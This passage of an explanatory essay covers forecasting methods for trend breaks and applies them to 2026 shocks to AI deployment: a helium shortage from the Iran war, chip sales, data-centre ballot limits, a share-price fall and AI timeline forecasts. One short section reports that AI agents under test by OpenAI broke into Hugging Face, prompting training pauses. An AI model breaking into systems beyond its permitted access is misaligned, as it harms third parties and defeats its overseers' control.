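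The one-in-ten estimate also doesn't show that breaks come in groups. The 1929 crash disturbed most of Perron's series, and one war may account for four of the 18 plateaus. A planner who relies on ten trends is therefore more likely to see nearly all of them hold for several decades and then several break at once than to see one break every decade.

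## How forecasters adjust when a trend breaks

When a data series jumps, a forecaster has to decide whether the model that worked until then still applies. People who must sign a lease or order a power plant often cannot wait for more data. Econometricians have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly with national statistics such as output, inflation and unemployment, because official forecasters publish their predictions and anyone can check them later.

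### Why the old model errs in one direction

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that the main cause of serious forecast failure is an unmodelled shift in the average level to which a series returns. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains why other faults in a model matter less.

Suppose a model of electricity demand leaves out the weather. Hot summers push demand above the forecast and mild summers push it below, but the errors roughly cancel as long as the average summer stays the same. The model is imprecise, but no more so than it was in the past. If a large factory then opens, average demand rises, and the model keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old average. Its forecasts stay too low until somebody changes that average. Even a model that had described the past perfectly would fail the same way.

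After the financial crisis of 2007–09, British productivity grew more slowly than before, but the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, kept predicting a return to the pre-2008 growth rate. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* compares a chart of these forecasts to a hedgehog, because they stick up like spines from the line showing actual productivity. American utilities made the same mistake with electricity demand after 1974.

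### One jump, two futures

Suppose a series rests at 10 and closes half of any gap to its resting level each period. A model predicts 10 for the next period, but the series jumps to 15, an error of 5. If the resting level has moved to 20, the series has closed half the gap between 10 and 20, and the next value will be 17.5. The old model still assumes a resting level of 10, so it predicts 12.5. Adding the last error of 5 to that forecast gives the correct value, 17.5.

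If the jump was a one-off disturbance, the resting level is still 10 and the next value will be 12.5, as the old model predicts. The corrected forecast of 17.5 is then 5 too high. The forecaster sees a value of 15 whether or not the resting level has changed.

| Period | Actual, level moved to 20 | Old model | Corrected | Actual, one-off jump | Old model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
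| 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 18.75 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 19.38 | 14.38 | 19.38 | 10.63 | 10.63 | 10.63 |

If the level has moved, the old model's forecasts are too low by 5 in every period. In general the error is (1 − *ρ*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), here 0.5 × 10, where *ρ* is the share of a gap that remains after one period, *μ*₀ is the old resting level and *μ*₁ is the new one. The error does not shrink as the series settles, because the old model keeps correcting towards *μ*₀.

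Adjusting a forecast for a one-off jump produces a single error of 5, while ignoring a lasting shift produces an error of 5 every period. This seems to favour adjusting, but only for someone who can revise the forecast every period. Five periods ahead, the two possible outcomes are about 19.8 and 10.2, and a company that commits now to a building or a workforce has to choose between them. Shopify bet on the higher outcome when online shopping jumped in 2020, while some forecasters of an urban doom loop bet on the lower one for San Francisco.

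### Adding back the last error

Many forecasters have long put a model back on track by adding its latest error to the new forecast, an adjustment called an intercept correction. This makes forecasts less precise when the trend hasn't broken. If errors are unrelated from one period to the next, adding the full error carries old noise into the new forecast and makes the typical error about 41% larger. Adding half of it makes the typical error only about 12% larger, but after a real shift it corrects only half of the error the shift caused.

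Castle and colleagues tested corrections on two British series around the 2008 recession. A simple model of annual output growth, estimated on data up to 2007, had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points between 2008 and mid-2011, and its forecasts were too high by 1.1 points on average. With an intercept correction, the typical error fell to 0.98 points and the average miss to 0.1.

Correcting for a shift made forecasts of unemployment between 2009 and 2014 worse, raising the typical error of one standard model from 0.90 to 1.10 points. Output had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. The relationship the model used, between unemployment and the gap between interest rates and growth, had not shifted, partly because it already included the Bank of England's rate cuts.

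Liu and Vasnev (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. They added half of the previous quarter's error to the average forecast in a quarterly survey of American professional forecasters. The table shows how much this changed the typical error.

| Series | 1969 to mid-2025 | The same, without 2020–22 | 2022 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 16% larger | 14% smaller | 26% smaller |
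| Economic output | 10% smaller | 15% smaller | 17% smaller |
| Industrial production | 15% smaller | 15% smaller | 3% smaller |
| Consumer prices (from 1981) | 1% smaller | No change | 30% smaller |

Unemployment jumped in the spring of 2020 and then fell quickly, so the correction carried a temporary error into later forecasts. Including the three pandemic years was enough to make the correction reduce accuracy over more than half a century of data. It improves accuracy if those years are left out, but to leave them out, a forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to know already that the jump was temporary.

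The gains also depend on knowing the last error in time, and forecasters in the survey submit their answers before the official figure for the current quarter exists. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that the forecasters could have known, nearly all the gain disappeared over the full period. Between 2022 and mid-2025, the best correction reduced the typical error by only 2% for unemployment, and by 12% for consumer prices. For industrial production, every correction they tried made the forecasts worse.

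### Letting recent data set the level

Forecasters can also stop assuming a fixed resting level and forecast from recent changes alone. In the worked example, the series has just risen by 5 to 15, and half of each change carries over to the next period, so the forecast is 15 + 2.5, or 17.5. This equals the corrected forecast, and Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent in this form. Because the formula no longer contains the old level, a shift in that level cannot distort the forecasts for long.

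A forecast based only on the latest data follows noise and measurement errors as readily as real shifts. One compromise replaces the old average with a temporary one estimated from a short stretch of recent data. Economics Observatory reports that this reduced the typical error in British productivity forecasts from 3.63 to 1.21 index points, though the test was favourable because productivity growth is now known to have shifted. For output growth in 2008–11, one version of the method had a typical error of 1.35 points, compared with 1.65 for the simple model. Another had a typical error of 1.80 points because it averaged over more quarters and reacted too slowly.

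### Averaging several forecasts

A forecaster who cannot choose between models can average their forecasts. This method became popular after a 1969 paper on forecasts of airline traffic in 1953, and Liu and Vasnev reuse that paper's figures. The two original forecasts had average squared errors of 196 and 188. Averaging the forecasts reduced the figure to 150, because one was sometimes too high when the other was too low. Adding half of the most recent error to the averaged forecast reduced the figure further, to 103.

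Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the models share. If every model was fitted to data from the same years before a shock, they will all tend to miss in the same direction. Castle and colleagues averaged 12 methods for forecasting output growth in 2008–11, and the typical error was 1.16 points, better than the simple model but worse than the best corrections. The average never came first or second in their tests. But it does protect a forecaster who cannot know beforehand which method will do best.

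In the worked example, the average of 12.5 and 17.5 is 15, which is wrong by 2.5 in either future. Equal weights also ignore the next observation. If the next value is 17.5, the corrected forecast should get more weight, and if it is 12.5, the old model should. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) presents a method that weights corrected and uncorrected forecasts by their recent errors, so a correction loses influence once it starts to make forecasts worse. Because the weights depend on past errors, they cannot improve the first forecast after a jump.

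### Testing for a break

Statistical tests for a break compare how well models with and without one fit the data, and they need data from after the break. With one new observation, a forecaster cannot even rule out a measurement error that statisticians will later revise. If the 15 in the worked example was a misreading of 10, the next value will be 10, and the corrected forecast of 17.5 will be 7.5 too high.

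The surge in American inflation in 2021 is a clear example of a break that tests detect too late. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, asks what a forecaster could have done in December 2020, when all the data still came from a period of low inflation. Standard tests could not detect a break in those data. A model that can switch between low-inflation and high-inflation regimes gave the high-inflation regime a negligible probability, because such a model can identify a new regime only from data produced under it.

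Finding the breaks correctly does not guarantee a good forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to monthly British output in 2019 and 2020, which included the lockdowns. One model ignored the breaks and described those years very poorly. The other, built by testing for a break at every date and keeping those that passed a strict test, closely followed the collapse and recovery. But the model that ignored the breaks forecast output from January 2021 to June 2022 far better.

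The simple model relied on little more than the similarity between one month's output and the next, so its forecasts stayed near the latest figure. In the detailed model, the lockdowns shifted the level of output but not the speed at which output adjusts. When the researchers allowed that speed to change at each break as well, forecasts after breaks of this kind improved markedly.

### Evidence from outside the series

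At first, forecasters cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a jump will fade or last, so they have to ask what caused it and whether the cause will persist. In 2020, for example, employers' plans for remote work after the pandemic predicted its later level much better than the pre-pandemic trend did.

Evidence about the cause can also explain why a usual relationship no longer holds. British output fell by a record amount in 2020, and a model that links unemployment to output predicted a large rise in unemployment. But the government's furlough scheme was paying much of the wages of workers whom firms kept on without work. Economics Observatory shows that the forecasts became accurate again once the model included an estimate of the scheme's effect.

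Forecasters can also use past shocks to adjust their predictions. Stevanović looked for an earlier period that resembled December 2020, when supply chains were under unprecedented strain, oil prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. The closest match was the 1970s. His model, estimated on data since 1960, predicted inflation of about 3.5% for 2021. He then added the errors that the same kind of model had made in 1978–79, which raised the forecast to 6.83%. Actual inflation averaged 6.93%. Professional forecasters' predictions averaged 3.9%, even though they could revise them during the year.

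The close match partly reflects hindsight, since Stevanović chose the reference year after the inflation had happened. But he reports that he made a similar forecast from the 1970s in May 2021, and that the gains hold for a wide range of other reference periods. The larger risk is choosing the wrong precedent. Inflation fell after the 2008 crisis, so a forecaster who chose that crisis as the closest match would probably have adjusted in the wrong direction. It was a reasonable match for forecasting growth, however. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 recession and recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2022) adjusted their growth forecasts for the pandemic by the errors that models had made in the financial crisis.

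*postshock* (2026) describes a software package that uses several other series that went through similar shocks to estimate how much to adjust a forecast, so the adjustment doesn't depend on a single precedent. An ordinary intercept correction, which shifts a forecast by its recent error, can't be made until the forecast for the series itself has missed. Forecasters using the package still have to decide which shocks count as similar.

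### What to prepare before a shock

Castle and colleagues' 2016 overview lists six requirements for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the model must already use that information, the forecaster must have a way to select a suitable model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. Few shocks meet all six, but forecasters can still prepare for a break whose date they cannot predict.

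The easiest step is to write down the conditions on which the forecast depends. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy prices rose sharply, and inflation reached 9.2%. Such a forecast is more useful if forecasters state how large a rise in energy prices would invalidate it, because readers then know when to stop relying on it. Even a failed forecast can be used to estimate what would have happened without the shock. Economists used forecasts from December 2019 in this way to measure the pandemic's effect on British output.

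The next step is to estimate the chance of a break. A 10% chance per decade, the rough figure from the historical counts, is about 1% a year. That gives a 19% chance of at least one break over 20 years and a 27% chance over 30 years. The estimate should come from a long record that includes earlier shocks. Recent calm years are a poor basis, as the inflation models showed in 2020.

A forecaster can then publish a range that allows for the trend either continuing or breaking. The index in the earlier example grows 7% a year, from 100 to about 197 in ten years. Without a break, ordinary errors might give a 90% range of 180 to 215. If there is also a one in ten chance that growth drops to 2% at some point in the decade, with every moment equally likely, half of the futures with a break end below about 155. Those are 5% of all futures, the share that a 90% range leaves out at the bottom, so the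 new range is about 155 to 215.

Farmer and Lafond's range for technology costs widens on both sides as the horizon grows, but this one stretches almost entirely downwards. The central forecast hardly changes. An 80% range would miss most of the risk, because its lower end would fall only from 184 to 177. Publishing the two futures side by side, with their probabilities, is therefore better than relying on a single range.

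Scenarios prepare people to act if a trend breaks. A useful scenario describes a possible break, the evidence that would show it had happened and what the organisation would do next. In the worked example, the forecaster would decide beforehand what evidence, such as signed contracts or a change in the law, would show that a jump to 15 was lasting. Scenarios take time to write, and people tend to base them on the last shock they remember. In early 2021, Americans over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, expected 4% inflation, while those under 40 expected 3%. The older group had usually expected slightly more inflation even in calm years, so memory did not necessarily make them better forecasters.

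### Chances for events that rarely happen

Many people object that such probabilities are invented. There have been too few pandemics and oil embargoes under modern conditions to calculate a reliable frequency, and no two are alike. A figure of 1% a year may give readers false confidence. Stevanović's case for the 1970s rests on what he calls essentially the only precedent in postwar American data.

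Forecasters can't estimate the chance of a break precisely. But a forecaster who publishes only a range that assumes no break is treating that chance as zero, and the historical record is good enough to reject that figure. The forecast needs only the chance that something will break the trend, not the frequency of each kind of shock. Wars and pandemics are each rare, but counting all breaks together gives forecasters more cases to work from, even if the count is rough.

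A rough probability is often enough for a decision. Suppose a utility can pay $20 million for the right to cancel half of a large order of power plants, and cancelling would save $500 million if demand growth broke. The right is worth buying if the chance of a break is above 4%. If the plausible range is 5% to 20% over the decade, the utility should buy it without waiting for a better estimate. If the right cost $50 million, the threshold would be 10%, which is within the plausible range, and the utility could not settle the question from the historical record. It might then do better to order fewer plants at first and decide on the rest after a few more years of demand data.

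## The shocks that hit AI deployment in 2026

Three shocks hit AI deployment in 2026. A war in Iran cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, which chip factories need. Over the summer, the largest American AI developers halted some training because of safety incidents with their own systems. In November, American voters approved dozens of local limits on data centres, and two days later technology shares had their worst day since April 2025.

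Of the 2026 shocks, the war has the best available counterfactual. The chip industry published a sales forecast about three weeks before the fighting began, and by March the companies that build the largest data centres had announced their spending plans for the year. Forecasters can compare both with what happened, much as economists used December 2019 forecasts to measure the pandemic's effect.

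### What people feared from the Iran war

On 28 February, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, a gas complex in Qatar that also produces helium. The operator stopped all production two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to Western commercial ships. Iranian drones also struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first confirmed military attack on data centres. Qatar later said some of the damage at Ras Laffan could take five years to repair.

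*How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Straits Times in late March, gave the fullest warning. Two South Korean companies make 80% of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI systems, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both countries get most of their helium from Qatar, and Taiwan gets more than a third of its liquefied natural gas from the Middle East. The article predicted that chip prices would rise as manufacturers competed for materials and production could eventually stop. Marko Papic, a strategist at BCA Research, expected severe damage to chip production unless ships were using the Strait of Hormuz again by about mid-April.

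Two researchers at an Indian think-tank argued in The Indian Express' *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment* that a helium crisis was unlikely, because chipmakers could outbid other buyers. They expected high energy prices to do more harm. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* argued that the greatest danger was the cost of capital. Expensive energy would raise inflation, which might lead central banks to raise interest rates, and AI companies that relied on borrowing would then struggle to get funding.

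### Chip sales and spending during the war

The war continued past the mid-April deadline. In early November, about 30% of the world's helium was still missing from the market, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist interviewed for the piece had not heard of any company closing a plant.

Chip sales grew much faster than the industry had expected before the war. In early February the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast sales of about $1 trillion for 2026, up from $791.7 billion in 2025, according to News Ghana's *Global Chip Sales Set to Reach US$1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, according to the association's figures in Dir.bg's *Световните продажби на чипове достигнаха рекордните 517,7 млрд. долара за тримесечие* (2026). That was 24.1% more than in the second quarter, which implies second-quarter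 sales of about $417 billion. Sales had grown by more than 20% in each of the two previous quarters, which implies first-quarter sales of at least $284 billion. The industry therefore sold more than $1.2 trillion of chips in nine months, well above its forecast for the whole year.

Most of this growth came from higher prices and a shift towards more valuable chips. The trade association SEMI (2026) reports that shipments of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, were 13.4% larger by area in the third quarter than a year earlier. Chip sales were about 2.5 times their level a year earlier, so revenue per square inch of silicon more than doubled. The comparison is rough because a wafer takes months to become a finished chip.

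Chip prices rose, as commentators had predicted, but the war probably explains little of the increase. Memory manufacturers had spent the previous year switching production to high-bandwidth chips, and prices of ordinary memory had already risen several-fold before the first strike. A helium shortage severe enough to hold back factories should also have reduced chip output, which seems to have grown. In December SEMI (2026) reported that sales of chip-making equipment were 45% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a third consecutive record.

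Data-centre companies also increased their spending. In March the largest American companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. At the end of July, five months into the war, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their total for 2026 could reach $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

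### Who went without helium

Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. If 30% of the supply disappeared and chipmakers paid whatever it took to keep buying the same amount, the helium left for everyone else would fall from 80% of the original supply to 50%, a cut of more than a third.

By the autumn the spot price of helium had tripled, and suppliers were rationing some customers. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, and the staff had to consider which machines to give up. A Minnesota chipmaker that buys from three suppliers was rationed by only one of them. The Indian researchers' prediction that chipmakers would outbid other buyers therefore seems to have held up better than the prediction that production would stop.

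The calculation probably understates the risk to chipmakers. Much of the remaining helium is of little use to them because only two plants, one in Qatar and one in the United States, traditionally supplied helium pure enough for chips. American exports rose 70% after the war began, but the United States cannot make up the shortage indefinitely. China temporarily blocked its own helium exports in July, according to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026). A longer war could still reduce chip production.

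The war could also have reduced sales growth already. There is no unaffected group to compare against, because chipmakers everywhere buy from much the same few suppliers. The figures show only that any loss was smaller than the growth in demand.

Transformer's warning about borrowing may have been the most accurate. American petrol prices rose more than 50% between January and the autumn, and interest rates rose late in the summer. By the autumn, investors were worried about the finances of neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Expensive energy usually adds to inflation, but it is unclear how much of the rate increase the war caused.

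The predictions about the Gulf are harder to check. Analysts expected companies to build new data centres elsewhere, and Gulf investment funds to put less money into American AI companies. But companies rarely announce the sites they decide against.

The war was an external shock to AI deployment because AI companies did not cause it. The attack on Amazon's data centres was a partial exception. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites served military purposes and were therefore legitimate targets. As armed forces rely more on commercial data centres, such attacks become partly a consequence of AI deployment.

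### Training pauses after safety incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, which it announced on 18 August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks, and in late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses were feedback from AI development itself, because the developers' own increasingly capable systems caused the incidents.

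### The vote against data centres

Public opposition to data centres grew quickly before the November elections. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area by August, up from 42% the previous summer. In mid-July New York became the first state to halt new data centres, with a moratorium planned to last one year, and 127 other American jurisdictions had similar moratoriums. The main complaint was the cost of electricity. University researchers projected that data centres would raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030.

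On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the final count in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, written the next morning, counts 45 measures, 33 of which had passed. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that 46 of the 47 votes decided over the whole year favoured limits. All of them agree that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

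Many of the successful measures were milder than the bans or halts on all planned facilities described in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Several apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Others require a public vote before a project can go ahead. About half of the measures were in Ohio, where voters in the cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with more than three-quarters of the vote.

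The elections for governor could affect far more construction than the local measures. Democrats won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or restrain data centres, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. One bank estimates that the three states hold more than 40% of planned American data-centre capacity, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wants to stop new approvals until the state legislature can pass protections in 2027.

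Two things could limit the Texas pause. Republicans still control the state senate, so Hinojosa cannot pass a strict law without them. She has also said that she wants data centres to benefit communities and does not want to stop them entirely. Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist who supports such pauses, suggests in The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* that they last less than a year, perhaps six months.

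The local votes were a response to the construction boom. The national result also had other causes, since voters were choosing a Congress during a war and a period of high energy prices. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but people often name several major factors.

The war may also have strengthened opposition to data centres. In March the Financial Times predicted that American gas companies would export more, raising energy prices at home, and electricity bills later became the opponents' main complaint. If the war did strengthen that opposition, it may have slowed construction by making voters angrier, even though it barely slowed chip production.

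### Why technology shares fell

American shares lost $3.2 trillion on Thursday 5 November, according to Al Mayadeen English's *AI Stock Crash Wipes $3.2trln off Wall Street in One Day* (2026). That figure covers 1,500 companies of every kind, though some reports treated it as the loss on technology shares alone. The Nasdaq Composite index, which is weighted heavily toward technology companies, fell 5.5% and lost about $2.5 trillion. The market's fall was the largest in dollars since at least 2000, but shares have fallen by a larger percentage in earlier crises.

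President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. Many investors similarly said that newly elected governors would slow construction and so reduce demand for chips. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this "a curious rewriting of history". They argue that investors had already realised that AI companies would not earn enough to justify their spending. On 14 October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell 17% the following week.

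Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together generated $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the money left after investment, in the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter of 2026 they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. Those three and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results, before the election. By the close on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite was nearly 12% below its record of 6 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Since it fell 5.5% that day, it must already have been about 7% below the record, so more than half of the decline came before that day's crash.

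But doubts about revenue were weeks old by then and do not explain why shares fell so far that day. Chip shares had their worst day since the depths of the pandemic. The election result was new, and reports of the crash mention little other fresh news apart from weak results at Qualcomm, a chipmaker.

The pattern of losses across companies does not show whether investors feared a pause in construction or doubted future revenue. Nvidia fell about 9% and its rival AMD 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which own many working data centres, fell only about 2%. Fear of a pause would explain this pattern, since a pause hurts the companies that sell chips for new buildings most. But doubts about revenue would have a similar effect, because data-centre owners that expect to earn less also buy fewer chips.

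The two explanations are compatible. The vote probably set off the fall, and earlier doubts about revenue made investors react so strongly. In Sornette's terms, an outside shock upset a system that was already unstable. Commentators may be giving the vote too much of the blame, much as people blamed Three Mile Island for a decline in reactor orders that had begun years earlier.

Share prices are also a poor guide to how much companies will build. CoreWeave's shares rebounded the next week. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, lowered its target valuation from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Selling the same stake would therefore raise 25% to 35% less money, but the company could make up the difference by selling a larger one.

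### How much construction is at risk

Banks and investors quickly estimated how much construction the elections could delay:

| Source of estimate | Share | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, a bank | About 30% | US capacity additions expected in 2028, at risk from possible pauses |
| Brad Gerstner, an investor | 25% to 35% | US construction in 2027, at risk |
| Evercore ISI, an investment bank | More than 40% | Planned US capacity in Texas, Georgia and Ohio |
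| Estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky | 41% | Planned capacity in states backing a pause |
| Estimate reported by Bloomberg | Half | Proposed US additions that could face stricter local scrutiny |

All five figures are forecasts or measures of exposure, and none is an estimate of how many projects will open late or by how long. For example, a Texas project that already has every permit counts towards Evercore's 40%.

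Many projects would have been late even without the elections. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reported in October that developers had not begun building half of the large data centres announced for the year. Morgan Stanley expected American developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips it expected manufacturers to sell. Suppose developers plan 100 data centres, a third of them cannot get power, and pauses stop 30 of the 100 at random. About ten of those 30 would have had no power anyway, so the pauses delay only about 20 that had power. An analyst who blamed the elections for all 30 delays would be wrongly assuming that every one of those data centres would otherwise have been on time.

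The evidence on cancellations is better, but it predates the vote. Local opposition stopped 16 American data-centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused permission for seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects had an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, probably spread over several years. Another group counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. That count includes delays, so the two figures do not show that opposition weakened during the year.

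Projects that already have approval will mostly continue. State law often protects a developer's vested rights, meaning the right to complete a project under the rules in force when officials approved it. New limits fall mainly on projects still waiting for permission, and they may help the owners of approved sites because fewer competitors can build. Construction can keep growing for years after new approvals slow down, as it did with the reactors that American utilities ordered in the 1960s.

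The effect after that depends on how the pauses end. If Texas resumes approvals after six months and developers build what they had planned, the delay will be a pulse. If they abandon some projects, it will be a level shift, and if new rules make every later project slower and more expensive, it will be a slope change. The analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off* expect the pauses to delay construction but not halt it. Developers might also move some projects to friendlier states if rules tighten. But moving abroad may not avoid opposition, since more than 100 groups held protests in 15 European countries days after the American vote.

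Some commentators think a slowdown would be useful. Kedrosky suggests that it might stop AI companies from building too much. If the industry can support only 100 new data centres and companies plan 1,000, opponents who stop the other 900 prevent a glut. MacCarthy and Klaus add that developers would compete less over training ever larger models and more over selling useful services. But the argument depends on whether a glut is coming, and in November technology companies were still struggling to find enough computing power for their customers. Chips and power are scarce now, but a glut could still follow if future revenue doesn't justify all the planned data centres.

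Forecasts of AI investment made around the time of the vote depend on these pauses being short. Bank of America estimated that the large data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is 57% more than the highest estimate for the four companies in 2026, although the bank may have counted more than four. Anthropic warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction of facilities it needs.

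### Did firms use less AI?

Businesses kept adopting AI during the war. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published in August 2026. A firm can start using AI in an afternoon through existing data centers, so adoption can grow without new ones.

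Revenue from cloud computing, which companies use to run AI and other software, also grew faster. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 28% year over year in the first quarter and 39% in the third. Growth at Microsoft's Azure rose from 40% to 48%. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures. Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of how much firms use AI because it includes ordinary software and the money AI developers pay to train their own models, and it rises when computing power becomes more expensive.

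Some large companies have become more careful about how they use AI. MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are switching from the most expensive models to cheaper ones to control costs, and that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from advanced AI tools. They also cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. This suggests that firms may spend less on each use of AI even as more of them adopt it.

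All of these usage figures predate the November vote. Data centres that are already approved will keep opening, so a shortage of new ones would probably reach users slowly, through higher prices or tighter usage limits. Companies' reported spending and sales for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to include any effect of the vote, which will probably be small.

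## How forecasts of AI allow for outside shocks

Companies and governments plan around forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing most office work. A war or a recession could push that date back by years. Some forecasters state that their date assumes no such shock and others give a very wide range of dates, but few have quantified the risk.

### What the published dates assume

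The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research within about two years. One milestone the group forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again.

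The August dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". That condition excludes wars, developers pausing training and voters blocking data centres, so the training pauses of 2026 do not count as errors in the forecast, and neither would a moratorium in Texas. The update came out three months before the November votes, so it could not have taken them into account.

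The same update estimates that AI is advancing 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, a step forecast to take 12 months would take 13 to 17. Outside events may explain some of the shortfall, but the scenario may also have been too optimistic.

Surveys of experts can set a similar condition. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, asks when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) will arrive, and sets no such condition. Its forecasters should therefore allow for wars and recessions, but they submit only dates, which don't show how much they have allowed for them.

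The philosopher Toby Ord allows for shocks by keeping his forecast very broad. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he puts the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He notes that the past nine years brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and suggests that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan or a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies. Ord also shows Kokotajlo's distribution, which has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ranges this wide leave room for shocks but don't show how much of the width is due to them.

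The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think-tank in Brussels, considered outside shocks but left them out of the main calculation behind its AI scenarios. Its researchers started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems will speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, which the researchers reduced to about ten scenarios. They left out a global recession, a public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan because they treated these as earlier causes that act through the nine questions. The choice was practical, since adding the three would have produced 4,096 combinations. But the scenarios describe what a world without automated AI research might look like, not how likely a recession is to produce one.

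### Putting a number on each shock

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the fullest attempt to quantify shocks, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They counted only AI already in use at large scale, so their estimate is partly a forecast of deployment.

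"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the probabilities. Five steps concern technology and production, such as making enough chips, and together have a probability of about 1.1%. The other five each concern avoiding a delay past 2043.

| Possible cause of delay | How they reached the figure | Chance of avoiding the delay |
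|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | A guess that people will probably not choose to stall AI | 70% |
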